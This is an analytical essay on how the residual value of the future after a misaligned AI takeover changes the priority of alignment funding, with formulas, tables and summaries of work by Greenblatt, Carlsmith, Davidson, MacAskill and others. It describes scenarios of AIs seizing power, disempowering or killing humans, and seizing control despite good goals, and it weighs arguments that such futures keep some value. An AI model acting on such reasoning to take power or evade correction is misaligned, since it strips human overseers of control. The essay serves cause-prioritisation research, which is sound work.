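# How the Value Left After a Misaligned AI Takeover Changes the Priority of Alignment

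## What a misaligned takeover is, and what could be left of the future's value

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intended. Much of the case for treating it as urgent rests on a scenario in which AI systems more capable than people, with goals nobody meant to give them, take permanent control of the world. People who take this scenario seriously argue at length over how likely it is and how to make it less likely. They spend less time on how much the future would be worth afterwards, and many have assumed it would be worth close to nothing. That assumption affects how to divide money and researchers between alignment and other problems, such as preventing pandemics or stopping a would-be dictator from seizing power with the help of AI. If a takeover left behind a future of some value, preventing the takeover would be worth less than if it left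 none.

### Takeover, extinction and lock-in

A misaligned takeover happens when AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control of the future, whether or not humans survive. For example, AI systems that run most of the world's factories, laboratories and weapons might stop taking orders. People might still live in their cities, but their decisions would no longer affect what happens to the planet or the space beyond it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, uses a narrower definition, in which the AIs go "egregiously" against their developer's intentions, no human group controls them, and they seize effectively all power. He excludes cases in which AIs obtain power from humans through deals that the AIs mostly keep, and cases in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power.

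In a human takeover, by contrast, one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting control. For example, a president might have an AI-run army that obeys only him. The AI would work as he intends, so the problem would be the president rather than the AI. The philosopher Adam Bales makes the same distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, and uses the term "disenfranchisement" for what humanity loses when AI systems take over. Humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, whether through voting, a dictator's whim or any other process in which people play a central role. Bales distinguishes this from incapacitation, the loss of the means to build a good life. A population could suffer one without the other, for example by being well fed but having no say in how its world is run.

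Extinction without successors means that humanity dies out and no AI civilisation follows. For example, an engineered virus might kill everyone before any machine could maintain itself, leaving nobody in control of the future. Value lock-in is an event after which the values of those in power are very unlikely to leave a narrow range. It can happen without anyone seizing power. A federation of elected governments might build its generation's moral code into the AI systems that enforce its laws, so that no later majority could change it. Billions of people would be alive and would share power, but they could not correct the mistakes in that code.

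Existential catastrophe is a wider category than misaligned takeover. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. If the survivors of a nuclear war never again rose above subsistence farming, that would be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody had seized control. Philosophers disagree over the details. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the options, including whether to count a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. On either reading, calling an outcome an existential catastrophe is a judgment about how much the world has lost, whereas "misaligned takeover" only describes who is in charge. Treating the terms as interchangeable therefore assumes an answer to how valuable an AI-run future would be, without arguing for it.

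Takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. The virus would cause extinction without a takeover, though if it struck after AI systems had learned to look after themselves, they might be left in control of an Earth they had never tried to seize. Greenblatt guesses that most takeovers would not cause extinction. He puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% given a takeover, and expects about half of the people then alive to die. AIs with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth on a scale that might boil the oceans. But a very slight motive to spare people might be enough to prevent this, because doing so would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The AIs might care a little themselves, or other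 beings who care might trade with them. Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that some such motive exists and about a 20% chance that something stops it from working, such as a race between AIs that cannot coordinate. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices. One reader replied that he could not go above 10 or 15% for AIs caring even "a little bit", and on that view extinction is much more likely.

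However, survival would not make the future a good one. Survival is plausible because it could require only a billionth of the available resources, but humanity might keep no more than that, leaving the AIs to decide what happens to the rest. Greenblatt himself expects the future to be much less good after a takeover, even if everyone survives.

### Residual value and the residual share

Residual value is the expected value of the future given a misaligned takeover. To compare it with anything it needs a scale. The zero point is extinction without successors. The unit is the expected value of a future under shared human control, that is, one in which power over advanced AI stays spread among many people. The residual share, r, is then a ratio:

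r = (expected value of the future given a misaligned takeover) ÷ (expected value of the future under shared human control)

If r = 0, a takeover is exactly as bad for the future as a dead planet. If r = 1, the future has the same expected value whether people or misaligned AIs are in control.

Both quantities are averages over many possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 90% chance of filling the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing (value 0), an 8% chance of producing a civilisation half as good as the human average (0.5), and a 2% chance of producing suffering as bad as the human average is good (−1). Then r = 0 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. If 22 percentage points shift from the first outcome to the second, r rises to 0.13, even though the worthless outcome is still by far the most likely, at 68%. So even if an AI-run future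 would probably be worthless, r is not necessarily near zero, because the improbable outcomes may account for most of the expected value.

The share can be negative, since a future can be worse than an empty one. This could happen only if the AIs keep humans alive or create other minds. Greenblatt writes, for example, that AIs that became preoccupied with humans during training might make universes that are "somewhat net negative". He thinks such motives are unlikely, and that the results would probably be far less bad than if someone had set out to maximise suffering.

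r can also exceed 1, because it is measured against the average future under shared human control, not the best possible one. People who share power may squander it, fight over it or lock in a bad moral code. If shared human control achieved 20% of the possible value on average and misaligned AIs achieved 30%, r would be 1.5. Few people have argued for a figure that high, but some have argued that r is above zero. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that certain unaligned AIs could be good successors to humanity. Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that alignment work is plausibly neutral for total utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare regardless of who has it.

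The comparison is with *shared* human control because, as Bales remarks, a cruel dictator losing power over society differs from a democratic public losing it. AIs that displaced the dictator might even improve things, so the value of a human takeover has its own symbol, h, on the same scale. The ratio also assumes that shared human control has positive value. Someone who expects human futures to hold more misery than happiness would be dividing by a negative number, and should compare the two values directly.

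### The assumption of near-total loss

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the "prevailing approach" to improving the long-run future as avoiding futures of roughly zero value, and his two examples are human extinction and misaligned AI takeover. Counting takeover among these futures amounts to setting r at about 0.

The habit goes back at least to Nick Bostrom, who argued in the early 2000s that for standard utilitarians, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. He summed up their duty in a maxim that the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry quotes: "Minimize existential risk!" Under this maxim, all existential catastrophes get the same absolute priority, with no allowance for degrees. Yet the reasoning behind it concerns the chance that colonisation eventually happens, and a misaligned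 AI might colonise space very thoroughly. The maxim therefore covers takeover only if we also assume that such colonies would be worth little or nothing.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. By metamorals he means, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals. He hoped for a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to imagine, but thought that only minds with values descended from ours would build it.

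Nate Soares (2022) put numbers on a similar view in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*. He and Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven bins, from "Strong Utopia", which realises at least 95% of the future's potential value, to "Strong Dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. The middle bin, "Unconscious Meh", is no worse than an empty universe and has little or no experience in it. Soares estimated that if humans deploy a misaligned superintelligence, there is about a 90% chance of a universe largely without conscious experience. He also ranked four kinds of future from best to worst: one that carries out humanity's considered wishes, one run by humans without enhanced minds, one run by a random alien species, and one run by a random misaligned AI. His vague intuition was that value falls by "a big factor" at each step.

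These forecasts do not convert neatly into r. Soares measures against the future's full potential, a more demanding standard than the average future under shared human control. His "misaligned" covers any superintelligence not aligned with what people would ideally want, so it includes near misses that Greenblatt's "egregiously" would exclude. And a reader who asked which meaning of "value" to use in a forecast was told to use their own, so two people may fill in the bins differently even if they agree about everything the AIs would do.

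Yudkowsky and Soares give different reasons for assuming that a misaligned takeover would leave almost nothing of value. Yudkowsky holds that human value has several dimensions, and that losing a single one can reduce the total to nothing. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether it had discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether that is possible. Such a mind would not correct itself, because by its own goals nothing is wrong. Soares expects some overlap between human and alien values because evolution would have shaped both through broadly similar processes, but AI training works quite differently. He also suspects that consciousness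 is an accident of human evolutionary history, and is about 90% confident that among hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. Soares calls his numbers rough and unstable. Yudkowsky's evidence consists of imagined minds that each lack exactly one thing, which leaves open whether real training would produce failures of that kind.

### Carlsmith's final premise

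In most statements of the case for alignment the assumption is easy to miss. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, gives it a line of its own. The report, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
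2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with large effects (more than a trillion dollars of damage, say).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
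6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Premises 1 to 5 are predictions that together describe a misaligned takeover. Premise 6 is a judgement about how bad the takeover would be, and a person can accept the other five and reject it. Carlsmith says that for anyone optimistic about the future that misaligned systems would try to create, the disempowerment of humanity is much less bad in expectation.

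Carlsmith considers several reasons for such optimism. One is that intelligent systems might converge on similar objectives because those objectives are right. He thinks this is a bad reason, since an AI programmed to lose at chess will not conclude, as it gets smarter, that it ought to win. Another is that they might converge on cooperation for strategic reasons. He finds this harder to judge, but would not rely on it where the AIs are much stronger than the humans. The systems that take over might also, by default, be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want, or share some human values. He does not pursue any of these far. His main reply is that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path for humanity, but people should choose it deliberately and with an understanding of what is at stake, and a takeover would force it on them before they had that understanding. This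 is a reason to avoid a takeover even for someone with no settled opinion about r, but it does not supply a value for r.

Carlsmith's overall estimate, about 5% in 2021 and above 10% by May 2022, is the probability that all six premises hold. It is therefore the chance of a takeover bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't measure how much value would be lost.

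## How residual value enters an expected-value comparison

To compare alignment with another cause, a funder needs to know how much a given amount of money spent on alignment raises the expected value of the future by making a takeover slightly less likely. A few lines of algebra show how that gain depends on the residual share.

### The gain from preventing a takeover

With extinction without successors at 0 and shared human control at 1, the four outcomes combine as follows:

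expected value = P(shared human control) × 1 + P(misaligned takeover) × r + P(human takeover) × h + P(extinction without successors) × 0

Suppose a research programme lowers the probability of a misaligned takeover by a small amount, e. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so some other outcome becomes more likely by the same amount. If that outcome has value v, the sum loses e × r and gains e × v:

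gain = e(v − r)

If shared human control takes the place of the takeover, v is 1, so:

gain = e(1 − r)

For example, suppose there is a 60% chance of shared human control, a 20% chance of a misaligned takeover, a 10% chance of a human takeover worth 0.4 and a 10% chance of extinction. If r = 0.1, the expected value of the future is 0.6 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.66. Moving one percentage point from misaligned takeover to shared human control raises it to 0.669, a gain of 0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.009. This gain does not depend on the original 20%, so two people who put the risk of takeover at 5% and 50% will agree about the gain if they agree about e and r. They may well disagree about e, though, because there is less risk to remove when the risk is small.

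| Residual share (r) | 1 − r | Gain from moving one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.001 |

The usual case for alignment belongs in the second row. For example, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists among that case's premises that the outcomes such AIs want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe". Raising r from 0 to 0.1 reduces the gain from preventing a takeover by a tenth, but the same increase from 0.8 to 0.9 halves it. If r is above 1, preventing a takeover makes the future worse in expectation, even if it costs nothing. If r is negative, preventing a takeover is worth more than preventing extinction, assuming shared human control follows in both cases.

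Setting v at 1 may be too generous. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* criticises treating advanced AI as having only two possible outcomes, a misaligned catastrophe or an AI that optimises for human values. Its example is Soares, who gave a 100% chance of utopia if humans manage to direct a superintelligence towards their ideal objectives. But people who know how to direct an AI may direct it towards something else. Suppose that preventing an AI takeover leads to shared human control 80% of the time and to a human takeover worth 0.4 the other 20%. Then v averages 0.88, and with r at 0.1 the gain is 0.78e instead of 0.9e. The unit already allows for the ordinary failures of people who share power, so lowering v for those failures would count them twice.

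### When a rival cause overtakes alignment

Imagine that a million dollars could go either to alignment or to preventing a would-be dictator from seizing power with AI. If shared human control replaces the dictator, the second project's value depends on h and on how much it lowers the risk, but r doesn't appear anywhere. Call its value b, and let k be the ratio e/b, which is how many times as cost-effective alignment looks when r = 0. For any other r, alignment is k(1 − r) times as cost-effective as the rival. The rival wins when this falls below 1, which happens when:

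r > 1 − 1/k

If alignment starts out twice as cost-effective as its rival (k = 2), the rival comes out ahead once r exceeds 0.5, and if alignment starts out ten times as cost-effective (k = 10), r has to exceed 0.9. At r = 0.3, a twofold lead shrinks to 1.4 and a tenfold lead to 7, so alignment still comes first. For alignment to be a hundred times less important than it looked, r would have to be 0.99. A much smaller r can reverse a small lead. If alignment were only 5% ahead, any r above about 0.05 would put it behind.

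So a moderate r rarely overturns a large lead. A person can reject the assumption of near-total loss and still put alignment first. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, for example, grants that it is "not at all clear" that a future dominated by power-seeking AIs would have zero or negative value, but still treats the dynamics that lead there as the biggest influence on how the long-term future goes. A negative r can also put alignment ahead when it starts slightly behind. At k = 0.8, alignment overtakes the rival once r falls below −0.25.

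Mistakes about k can matter more than mistakes about r. People often estimate an alignment researcher's effect by guessing the chance that the whole field prevents a disaster and dividing by the number of people in it. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that this gives the average effect, whereas someone deciding whether to join needs the effect of one more researcher. The commenter thought that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of preventing a disaster and 500 have a 7% chance. The average researcher contributes 0.01 percentage points, but each of the second 500 adds only 0.006. Correcting for this cuts a twofold lead to 1.2, so the rival wins if r exceeds 0.17. A tenfold lead falls to 6, and the rival wins only if r exceeds 0.83.

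The condition also assumes that the rival's value does not depend on r, which is not true of every rival. Preventing extinction, for example, saves some futures that will later end in a misaligned takeover, so it becomes more valuable as r rises and would overtake alignment at a lower r than the formula gives.

### Uncertainty about r

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman wrote that people who work on alignment, himself included, had not thought enough about whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their own values than a world with unaligned AI. He asked whether they expected the value of the unaligned world to be something that "rounds to zero". One reply estimated that, compared with a future controlled by the writer's own considered values, human control would keep about two-thirds of the value and AI control about a ninth. The writer called these numbers "incredibly unconfident".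 Taken at face value, they make r equal to 1/9 ÷ 2/3, or about 0.17, which would reduce a twofold lead for alignment to 1.7.

The fractions also leave out what the writer called acausal trade, meaning deals between civilisations that cannot communicate but can predict what each other would do. The writer guessed that such trade might account for half the value of a future under misaligned AI. That future would then be worth 2/9, and if trade adds the same amount to human control, r rises to about 0.29. Another person in the discussion had a best guess below zero, partly because they gave some weight to moral views that put preventing suffering first.

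Someone who finds all these guesses plausible can use the mean of r, provided that the size of e has nothing to do with the value of r. The expected gain is then the mean of e multiplied by one minus the mean of r, and the spread of r around its mean makes no difference. Suppose Anna is sure that r is 0.3, while Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that it is 0 and a 30% chance that it is 1. Ben thinks a takeover would most likely destroy everything of value and Anna doesn't, but both should multiply e by 0.7 if they maximise expected value. A person who is especially averse to the worst outcomes might not accept this.

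A middling mean therefore doesn't require believing in middling futures, though there are also reasons to believe in them. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues against "Dichotomy", roughly the idea that futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Its reasons are that different groups may end up with separate shares of the future's resources, and that Dichotomy does not hold up under moral and empirical uncertainty. For example, if AIs with decent values held a fifth of the galaxies after a takeover, the future might be worth about a fifth of what it would be if they held them all.

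Because only the mean matters, a small chance of an extreme outcome can outweigh all the other possibilities. MacAskill suggests that if we survive this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones, which he defines as those at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that is roughly right for shared human control, a best feasible future is more than 10 times as good as the expected future under shared human control. A 3% chance that a misaligned takeover leads to such a future would by itself add at least 0.3 to r.

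The low end could matter as much. In the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one person argued that if humans survive, the most likely outcome is an all-powerful AI that narrowly misses being aligned and causes a great deal of suffering. Such an AI would care enough about people to keep them alive but lack one or two other parts of human values, which might be enough to make life bad. A critic replied that when alignment fails, the AI's goals usually wouldn't involve people at all. It might maximise its own reward signal, for example, or have completely alien goals. Nearly all of these failures would end in extinction, the critic argued, so alignment would have worked in most futures where humans survive.

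Even if the critic is right about that, near misses could still affect r, because they may be bad enough to matter even at a probability of 1%. Suppose that 96% of takeovers are worth 0, 3% lead to a future worth 10, and 1% are near misses worth −10. Then r is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If near misses instead make up 3% of takeovers and worthless futures 94%, r falls to 0. If the shares are 5% and 92%, r is −0.2. These three cases give gains of 0.8e, e and 1.2e, and no experiment could distinguish between them today.

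The commenter who gave the fractions under Neyman's post guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computation might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If the 1% of near misses were that bad, they would be worth −50 each, and r would be −0.2 rather than 0.2. But the commenter saw no convincing scenario in which AIs would aim for extreme harm, and expected mostly no value, with some chance of some value. Suffering produced as a by-product of other goals would probably be far less intense than the maximum. On that view, extremely bad outcomes are unlikely, and r is more likely to be slightly positive.

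### Which takeovers the work prevents

All this assumes that alignment work prevents good and bad takeovers in the same proportions in which they would otherwise occur, which may be false. If alignment is hard, takeover is more likely, and the AIs that take over may also have worse values.

Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, argued that AIs which seized power might still use it fairly well, because developers reward AIs for being kind and helpful and can watch them much more closely than evolution or society ever watched people. In the comments, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, replied that this was correct if alignment is easy and incorrect if it is hard. He thought it would be easy enough if developers only trained AIs on text and then made small adjustments using human ratings or written principles. But he expected them to rely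 much more on reinforcement learning that rewards an AI for outcomes, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, which he thought would probably make alignment much harder. Davidson agreed that difficulty affects the chance of a takeover, but asked whether it also affects "the badness of takeover conditional on it happening". The answer was that it affects both, because it determines how likely an AI is to have values that lead it to take over and how bad those values would be if it did.

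Others in the discussion disagreed about how bad misaligned AIs would be. One thought that developers could control an AI's values through its training data, even with much more reinforcement learning, and suggested adding artificial texts about human values early in training. A second pointed out that reinforcement learning often produces goals quite different from the intended ones, and saw no reason to expect these goals to be recognisable to humans. A third replied that this evidence was mostly about whether AIs care about what we tell them to, whereas Davidson's claim was that they would care about things humans have concepts for. The second accepted the point, since researchers can usually describe the mistaken goal in ordinary words in the simple cases they have studied, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. The same person expected this to become less true in more complex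 systems, but called that an intuition.

A two-state example shows how the link between difficulty and values changes the calculation. The numbers are invented.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is the actual world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a misaligned takeover | 10% | 60% |
| Value of the future after a takeover | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reduction in takeover risk from project A | 1.6 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
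| Reduction in takeover risk from project B | 0.4 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

The overall chance of a takeover is 35%, of which 5 percentage points come from the easy world and 30 from the hard one. So r, the expected value of the future given a takeover, is 5/35 × 0.5, or about 0.07. Simply averaging the two worlds' values would give 0.25, which is too high because most takeovers happen in the hard world.

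But r = 0.07 is the wrong value for judging either project. Both lower the overall chance of a takeover by one percentage point, so using r = 0.07 would give each a gain of 0.0093. Of the takeovers that project A prevents, 80% are in the easy world, where the AIs would have built something half as good as the human average. The average r for the takeovers A prevents is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its gain is only 0.006. Of the takeovers that project B prevents, 20% are in the easy world, so the average r is 0.1 and the gain is 0.009. Project B is worth 50% more than project A, although both reduce the chance of a takeover equally. A third project worth 0.007 should rank between them, but using r = 0.07 would put it below both.

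In general, the r to use is an average in which the weight of each possible world is its probability multiplied by the reduction in takeover risk there:

r (prevented takeovers) = [P(easy) × e(easy) × r(easy) + P(hard) × e(hard) × r(hard)] ÷ [P(easy) × e(easy) + P(hard) × e(hard)]

If a project removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds, this equals the average over all takeovers, 0.07 in the example.

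Real alignment research may be somewhere between A and B. If alignment is easy enough, developers will solve it without extra help, and if it is hard enough, extra help won't be sufficient. The philosopher Lukas Gloor suggested in a 2022 comment that alignment research has the most impact between these extremes. A reader of Davidson's post applied this to r, arguing that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where humanity only just failed to solve the problem with worlds where it only just succeeded, and that nearly aligned AIs are more likely to keep some human values. If so, the takeovers that research prevents would have been better than the average takeover, and preventing them is worth less than the average would suggest. But if an almost aligned AI is the kind most likely to keep people alive in bad conditions, the takeovers where alignment came closest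 to succeeding might be the worst ones, and preventing them would be worth more than e.

The link between difficulty and values might also be weak. Davidson distinguishes an AI's long-term goals from its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction. An AI with good goals might still seize power if it thought it could achieve more that way. He concludes that a takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals are bad. Similarly, the difficulty of alignment might be only limited evidence of bad goals, if the hard part is getting AIs to accept correction and teaching them decent goals is comparatively easy. In the two-state example, suppose the future after a takeover in the hard world is worth 0.4 instead of 0. Then r is 0.48 for project A and 0.42 for project B, and their gains are 0.0052 and 0.0058. The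 choice between them would no longer matter much, but each would be worth only a little over half of what it would be at r = 0.

Davidson is less confident about future systems. He expects more of their training to use automatically scored tasks, which would reward drives such as making steady progress and avoiding unnecessary steps. AIs with mostly those drives might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects them to create a lot of value by human standards. His argument makes a weak link more plausible, but it depends on developers teaching good goals to AIs they have failed to make cooperative, and nobody has yet seen such an AI.

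The future that replaces a takeover may not be average either. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) argues that the value of the future given that we only just prevented a particular disaster may differ from the value of the future overall. Suppose we don't know whether humans can ever become fully peaceful. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a world of peaceful humans or of violent ones, but a nuclear war is more likely if humans are violent. Preventing nuclear war therefore tends to save violent worlds, whose futures might be worse. Critics answered that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weak evidence about human nature, and that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Similarly, a civilisation that only just avoided an AI takeover might have been reckless or badly divided, and might handle the rest of its future badly too. If such futures are worth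 0.8 and the takeovers they replace would have been worth 0.4, the gain is 0.4e, compared with 0.6e if the futures were worth the ordinary average of 1.

### When a better estimate would change a decision

Learning more about r is useful only if the answer could change what someone does. In a choice between alignment and a rival with a fixed value, it could do so only if the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1 − 1/k. Suppose a donor thinks r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. If k is 10, alignment is ten times as good as the rival in the first case and four times as good in the second. The donor should fund alignment either way, so even a perfect study of r would not change the decision.

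If k is 1.5, the same study could be valuable. The rival is the better choice once r exceeds 0.33, so with a mean of 0.3 the donor should narrowly prefer alignment, for an expected gain of 1.05 times what the rival offers. A donor who knew the true value of r would choose alignment if r were 0, gaining 1.5, and the rival if r were 0.6, gaining 1. The expected gain would then be 1.25, about 19% more from the same money. Real studies would be much less reliable, so they would be worth less. Gloor often reasons about which worlds an action saves, but he is not sure that this ever leads him to useful conclusions, because the effects of new technology are hard to predict. Another commenter on trammell's post doubted that the question was worth more than a few days of study, because it soon requires estimating things like what a future would look like if humanity had narrowly avoided an AI disaster.

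Some questions about r could affect decisions even when alignment has a large lead. One is whether the takeovers that a project prevents would be better or worse than average, since this affects the choice between alignment projects as well as between causes. Another is how likely the extreme outcomes are. One new argument is unlikely to change an estimate of 0.2 much if the estimate is based on many moderately good futures. But if it depends on a 3% chance of a future worth 10, an argument that halves that chance lowers the estimate by 0.15.

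A funder with a large budget can divide its money between causes, so its choice changes more gradually with r than that of a person choosing a career. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a cause buys the same amount of extra value, and that a doubling for alignment is worth k times as much as a doubling for the rival when r = 0. The funder then does best by giving alignment k(1 − r) dollars for every dollar it gives the rival. With k = 2, raising r from 0 to 0.3 lowers alignment's share of the budget from 67% to 58%. With k = 10, the same change lowers it from 91% to 88%.

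## Survival, flourishing and where a partly valuable takeover is counted

A funder who cares about the long-run future can divide money between preventing catastrophes and improving the futures in which none happens, for example by working out good rules for settling other star systems. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell built a model that compares these two uses of money. A misaligned takeover can count as a catastrophe or as a future without one, depending on how much value it leaves, so the model's implications for alignment are easy to misread.

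### The model and its numbers

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. This is a more demanding unit than the one behind r, where 1 is the average future under shared human control. They begin with:

expected value = P(survival) × (value given survival) + P(non-survival) × (value given non-survival)

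Survival means that nothing happens by 2100 to lock in a worthless future. The value given non-survival is then zero, so the second half of the formula disappears:

expected value ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a worthless future this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid one.

Civilisation also has to last through later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell leave out the chance that it will, because they assume that nobody today can change this chance and that it therefore multiplies the value of every option equally. One reader objected that surviving until 2100 achieves little if extinction follows. But a 50% chance of lasting would halve the gains from both kinds of work and leave their ratio the same.

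In their main illustration, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing all the risk of non-survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk of non-survival.

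The ratio is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing:

relative scale = S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

In the illustration this is 4 × 9 = 36. MacAskill and Trammell give a range of estimates that they consider reasonable:

| S | F | Scale of non-flourishing relative to non-survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

They lean towards the higher end and settle on a figure of about 100.

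Some readers thought these survival odds were too high. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that announced the essays, Seth Herd wrote that people become more pessimistic the longer they work on alignment, and that nobody who looks in detail can defend a risk below 10%. Another commenter, Arepo, replied that people who have studied the pessimistic arguments and rejected them have much less incentive to promote their views, so it is very hard to know how many there are. Ben West pointed out that MacAskill's example already includes a 20% risk. Under the formula, with F at 10%, non-flourishing is still 9 times as large a problem as non-survival when the risk of non-survival is 50%, and the two are equal only when that risk reaches 90%. MacAskill says his argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

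### Doubts about what the work can achieve

These ratios compare only the sizes of the two problems, and money may do little about a large problem. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less money and labour than Surviving, and that progress on it is 10 to 100 times harder. They treat these two factors as roughly cancelling out. With a relative scale of 100, extra money would then do about 100 times as much good if spent on Flourishing rather than Surviving, but they claim only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". They claim less than their estimates imply because they trust the tractability estimate least, and they say that if their case fails, it is probably because of tractability.

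They give several reasons for doubt. Most people want to stay alive, so a group warning about engineered viruses only has to convince them that the danger is real. A group campaigning for the rights of digital minds has to make people care about something new, possibly against their own interests. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas governments have to agree on rules for space. Many important decisions will also come late in a period of very fast AI progress, when AI systems may be doing most of the thinking and early human work may no longer be relevant. New fields also take years to build, and in August 2025 MacAskill and Trammell wrote that work on the most neglected areas looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. They remain hopeful mainly because alignment once looked just as unpromising to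 them, and dozens of organisations now work on it, up from almost none a decade earlier.

Improvements might also fade. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that extinction is permanent, while a change to society's values may not last unless something locks it in. MacAskill answered that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

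*Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 post, criticizes "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of putting existential risk first. One commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a reason to expect slow progress on Flourishing, though it applies less to alignment research, which can improve the future without such an agreement.

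### The near-zero cut-off

The model requires the value given non-survival to be about zero, but MacAskill and Trammell say that on many views a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to leave exactly nothing of value. If only futures worth exactly zero counted as non-survival, almost all alignment research would therefore count as work on Flourishing. They instead count an outcome as non-survival if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where a best feasible future is 100%.

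As a result, some takeovers lower S and others lower F. If AIs filled the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing, that would count as non-survival. If they also created enough happy minds to reach 0.2% of the best feasible value, it would count as survival, even if they had killed every human. A future full of suffering would also count as survival, since its value is far from zero. MacAskill and Trammell concede that the division "can be unintuitive", but could not think of a better one. They say it at least puts the classic takeover scenarios, which lose essentially everything, under non-survival.

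The value of r at the cut-off depends on how good the average future under shared human control is:

| Shared human control, as a share of the best feasible future | r at the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

If human futures are worth 10% of the best feasible one, a takeover counts as survival once r exceeds 1%. The rough estimates under Neyman's post imply an r of about 17%, far above that threshold. If human futures are worth only 1% of the best feasible one, a takeover can keep almost 10% of their value and still count as non-survival.

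Suppose the risk of misaligned takeover is 20%, there is no other danger, and human futures are worth 0.10. The table shows three possibilities for how much value remains after a takeover.

| Value after a takeover | S | F | Expected value | Gain from ending takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Always 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Half the time 0, half the time 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

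When takeovers always leave 0.05, they all count as survival, so S is 1 and F is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. Ending the takeover risk would raise the expected value from 0.09 to 0.10, half the gain when takeovers leave nothing, but judging alignment by S alone would miss this gain because S is already 1. In the bottom row, takeovers have the same average value, so r is still 0.5 and the gain is still 0.01, but S is 0.9 because half the takeovers are worthless.

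Close to the cut-off, a small change in the value left after a takeover can change S a great deal. If every takeover left 0.0009, S would be 80%. Raising that to 0.0011 would raise S to 100%, but the gain from ending takeover risk would fall only from 0.01982 to 0.01978.

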